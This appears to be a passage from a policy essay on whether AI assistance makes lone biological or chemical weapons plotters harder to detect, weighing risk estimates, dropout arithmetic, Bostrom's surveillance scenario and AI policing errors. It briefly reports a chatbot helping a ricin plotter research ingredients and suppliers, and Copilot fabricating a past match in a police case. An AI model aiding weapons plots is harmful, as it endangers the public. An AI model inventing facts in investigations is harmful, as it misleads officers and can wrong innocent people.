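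In this scenario the 65% and 26% stay the same. Righetti explains in a footnote that he expects two effects to roughly cancel out. The few novices who could make a virus today would be exceptionally able, and probably good at avoiding other mistakes. AI would bring in less able people, who would be easier to catch, but it would also help them plan. He has no data on the size of either effect, and the result depends heavily on both. With his central estimates, the annual risk would be about 2% if AI doubled the 26%, and about 0.7% if the influx of less able people halved it.

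Most of the experts Righetti interviewed thought these practical obstacles were much easier to overcome than the laboratory work. If they are right, detection is already a weak barrier to a small biological project, so AI can weaken it less. One of his examples is an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California. The authorities found it through a breach of building regulations and had not known what was inside.

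AI companies also base their decisions on what their models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models could help novices make weapons. OpenAI's criterion is whether a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". None of the criteria described in the report covers how long a project would take or who might discover it. This is understandable, because a company can test what a model knows about virology far more easily than it can test whether a shopkeeper would become suspicious. But it means that a high danger rating is little evidence of how likely a project is to be detected.

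### The case that AI weakens detection

The simplest argument is that a plotter can ask an AI model what he would once have had to ask a person. Klempner (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that AI can act as a lone attacker's partner or mentor. Unlike a manual, an AI model may be able to explain why a particular attempt failed. Klempner works for Alice, which sells AI safety services and so has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the argument seems reasonable.

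His own evidence makes it less clear that detection would suffer. He cites a study in which 53% of lone actors were socially isolated. An isolated man probably wasn't going to approach a chemist anyway, so a chatbot would not spare him a risky conversation. It would give him help he would otherwise have gone without, making him more capable but no harder to find. The argument works better for someone like Glendon Crawford, who did look for help, but people like him tend to expose themselves in other ways.

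Klempner also argues that AI makes people less likely to abandon a plot. He presents it as an established fact that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed doubles. Righetti uses the same pattern but treats it as a rough approximation, drawn from case studies, a survey and his own judgement. He estimates that 16% of people who put in a month's work on such a project would last six months and 8% would last a year.

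Suppose that 1,000 people complete that first month of work, that everyone who lasts long enough finishes, and that the detection hazard is 0.1 a month (an invented figure). If the work takes a year, about 24 finish undetected. If AI cuts it to six months, about 88 do. Slightly more than half of that increase comes from people who would otherwise have given up, and the rest comes from having less time in which to be detected. A study of detection alone would therefore leave out much of the danger of faster work.

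The argument that one person could do a team's work has grown stronger now that AI systems can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents can now operate specialised biological software and laboratory equipment. This could eventually replace some skilled workers. But most automated laboratories belong to companies and universities, so a plotter who used one in place of an accomplice would still depend on a supplier whose staff might ask questions.

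### The case that projects stay visible

Sceptics reply that people who get advice from AI still have to obtain chemicals and rent a workshop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experts who think getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. The Gujarat ricin case fits this view. Alexe cites an assessment that the doctor had used at least one public chatbot to research ingredients and possible suppliers. He had still not managed to make usable ricin when police arrested him.

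However, physical steps aren't always detectable, especially if the goods are ordinary. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mainly because the poison was so crude. That record is reassuring because it suggests the work is hard, but it isn't evidence that anyone was monitoring the plotters, and better advice might make the work easier.

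The sceptics have better evidence for their claim that people talk. Righetti cites three studies of lone attackers. In two of them, 21% and 26% of the attackers had revealed details or specific intentions. In the third, which used a much broader definition, 76% had leaked something about their plans. But he also cites research in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days from their first preparatory act to arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. The lone attackers' average is far longer than Kaplan's 270 days, partly because Kaplan started counting only when there was a concrete plan. Nobody knows how much of the 1,900 days the attackers spent doing things a neighbour could have noticed.

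Most of this evidence also predates chatbots, which give a lonely plotter somewhere else to confide. That may make him easier or harder to find. In principle, researchers could find out which by comparing recent cases with older ones.

The two arguments are easier to compare one activity at a time.

| Activity | Likely effect of AI | What evidence there is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Shortening | Good evidence from trials, though this was rarely the riskiest stage |
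| Asking an expert for help | Removal in some cases | None on how often plotters ask a chatbot instead |
| Finding money or helpers | Little change | A few cases, such as Crawford's |
| Buying materials | No change to the first order; repeat orders could fall or rise | None, because no trial has counted real orders |
| Keeping a workspace | Shortening if the work goes faster | None |
| Making and testing | Shortening if fewer attempts fail | One laboratory trial, with a clear time saving on one task |
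| Delivery | Little change, apart from quicker planning | Expert ratings of written plans |
| Talking about the attack | Unclear | Older studies of lone attackers |

Asking an expert for help is the only step that AI could plausibly remove entirely. In the step model, removing it could greatly reduce the risk of detection, because approaching a stranger may be the riskiest thing a plotter does. But the effect could be small if most people who attempt such projects would never have asked an expert.

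### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom starts from the possibility that the remaining obstacles will one day disappear. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials.

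Bostrom thinks such a discovery would be disastrous in today's world, because states cannot reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and among billions of people a few would want to cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. One remedy is preventive policing that can stop almost anyone from doing something extremely dangerous. It would have to stop very nearly everyone, because if 1,000 people a year tried (an invented figure) and the authorities caught 99.9% of them, one would still succeed each year. By comparison, the authorities foiled 82% of the plots on START's American list.

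To show what it might take to stop people from using a technology that could destroy civilization, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he warns that it could entrench a tyranny. He also doesn't claim to know that such a technology is possible, only that if it is, people may have to choose between surveillance on this scale and ruin.

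Civil-liberties groups object to much milder measures. Statewatch's *Networks of (in)security* (2025) criticises the spread of pre-emptive, automated counter-terrorism and argues that people harmed by such systems find it extremely hard to get redress. New Lines Magazine's *Technology Is Handing Power Back to Autocrats* describes governments using the same tools to silence critics by tracking dissidents, reading their messages and stealing private videos for blackmail.

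There is also a practical objection. Bostrom proposes watching everyone because, in his scenario, the materials are too common to control, but current biological projects need some materials that can be controlled. The forecasters who thought screening and AI safeguards could cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% did not assume general surveillance. Controls on a few dangerous materials intrude on far fewer people, so it makes sense to try them first. If AI ever made a catastrophic weapon possible with ordinary goods alone, this objection would fail, and Bostrom's choice would be much harder to avoid.

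### Are states already winning?

Thomas Hegghammer, who worked on the comparison of plots and attacks, thinks technology has helped states more than their enemies. In *Resistance is futile* (2021), he argues that the war on terror greatly increased state power, partly because of digital surveillance. Islamic State never set up a full branch in Europe, because Western security services would have destroyed it. Individual attackers still got through, but none struck more than once.

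Digital surveillance doesn't explain all of the timing. Hegghammer dates the effective collapse of the last high-impact groups based in the West, in the Basque Country and Northern Ireland, to the 1990s, when most people did not yet carry a phone. His argument is also strongest for organisations with regular meetings, staff and a propaganda office, none of which a person building a weapon alone has. If AI let one person do the work of ten, it would shift weapons projects towards lone plotters, whom states find hardest to catch.

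AI could also reduce the labour needed for searching. Foreign Affairs (2020) notes that software lets authoritarian governments monitor many more people with fewer staff. In Kaplan's queueing model, this would be equivalent to having more available agents. An article in Lawfare describes two possible futures, in one of which AI favours large, centralised powers and governments might quickly unravel insurgent networks. It cannot show which future is more likely. It also notes that even a simple tip line for text messages seems to help states find insurgents.

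In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. The system checks faces against a watchlist, so it would not pick out a plotter whom nobody suspects.

Detecting suspicious things automatically is harder. In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't realise this and raised the alarm, and armed police handcuffed the boy.

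AI can also put false information into an investigation. West Midlands Police in England cited an earlier match that never took place in its case for keeping supporters of an Israeli football club away from a match in Birmingham. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had produced the error. A similar error in a terrorism file could lead officers to pursue an innocent person or drop a real suspect.

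None of these cases involved a secret weapons project. Intelligence services may have used AI to find such projects, but they have good reasons not to say so, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether their tools are improving faster than the plotters'. Errors may also lead people to see the police as careless or intrusive, and some of them may then not report what they notice. City Journal, which is sympathetic to police technology, reports growing public distrust of it in the United States, with city councils trying to limit the data that some companies collect. Better software would have to make up for any lost tips before it improved detection.
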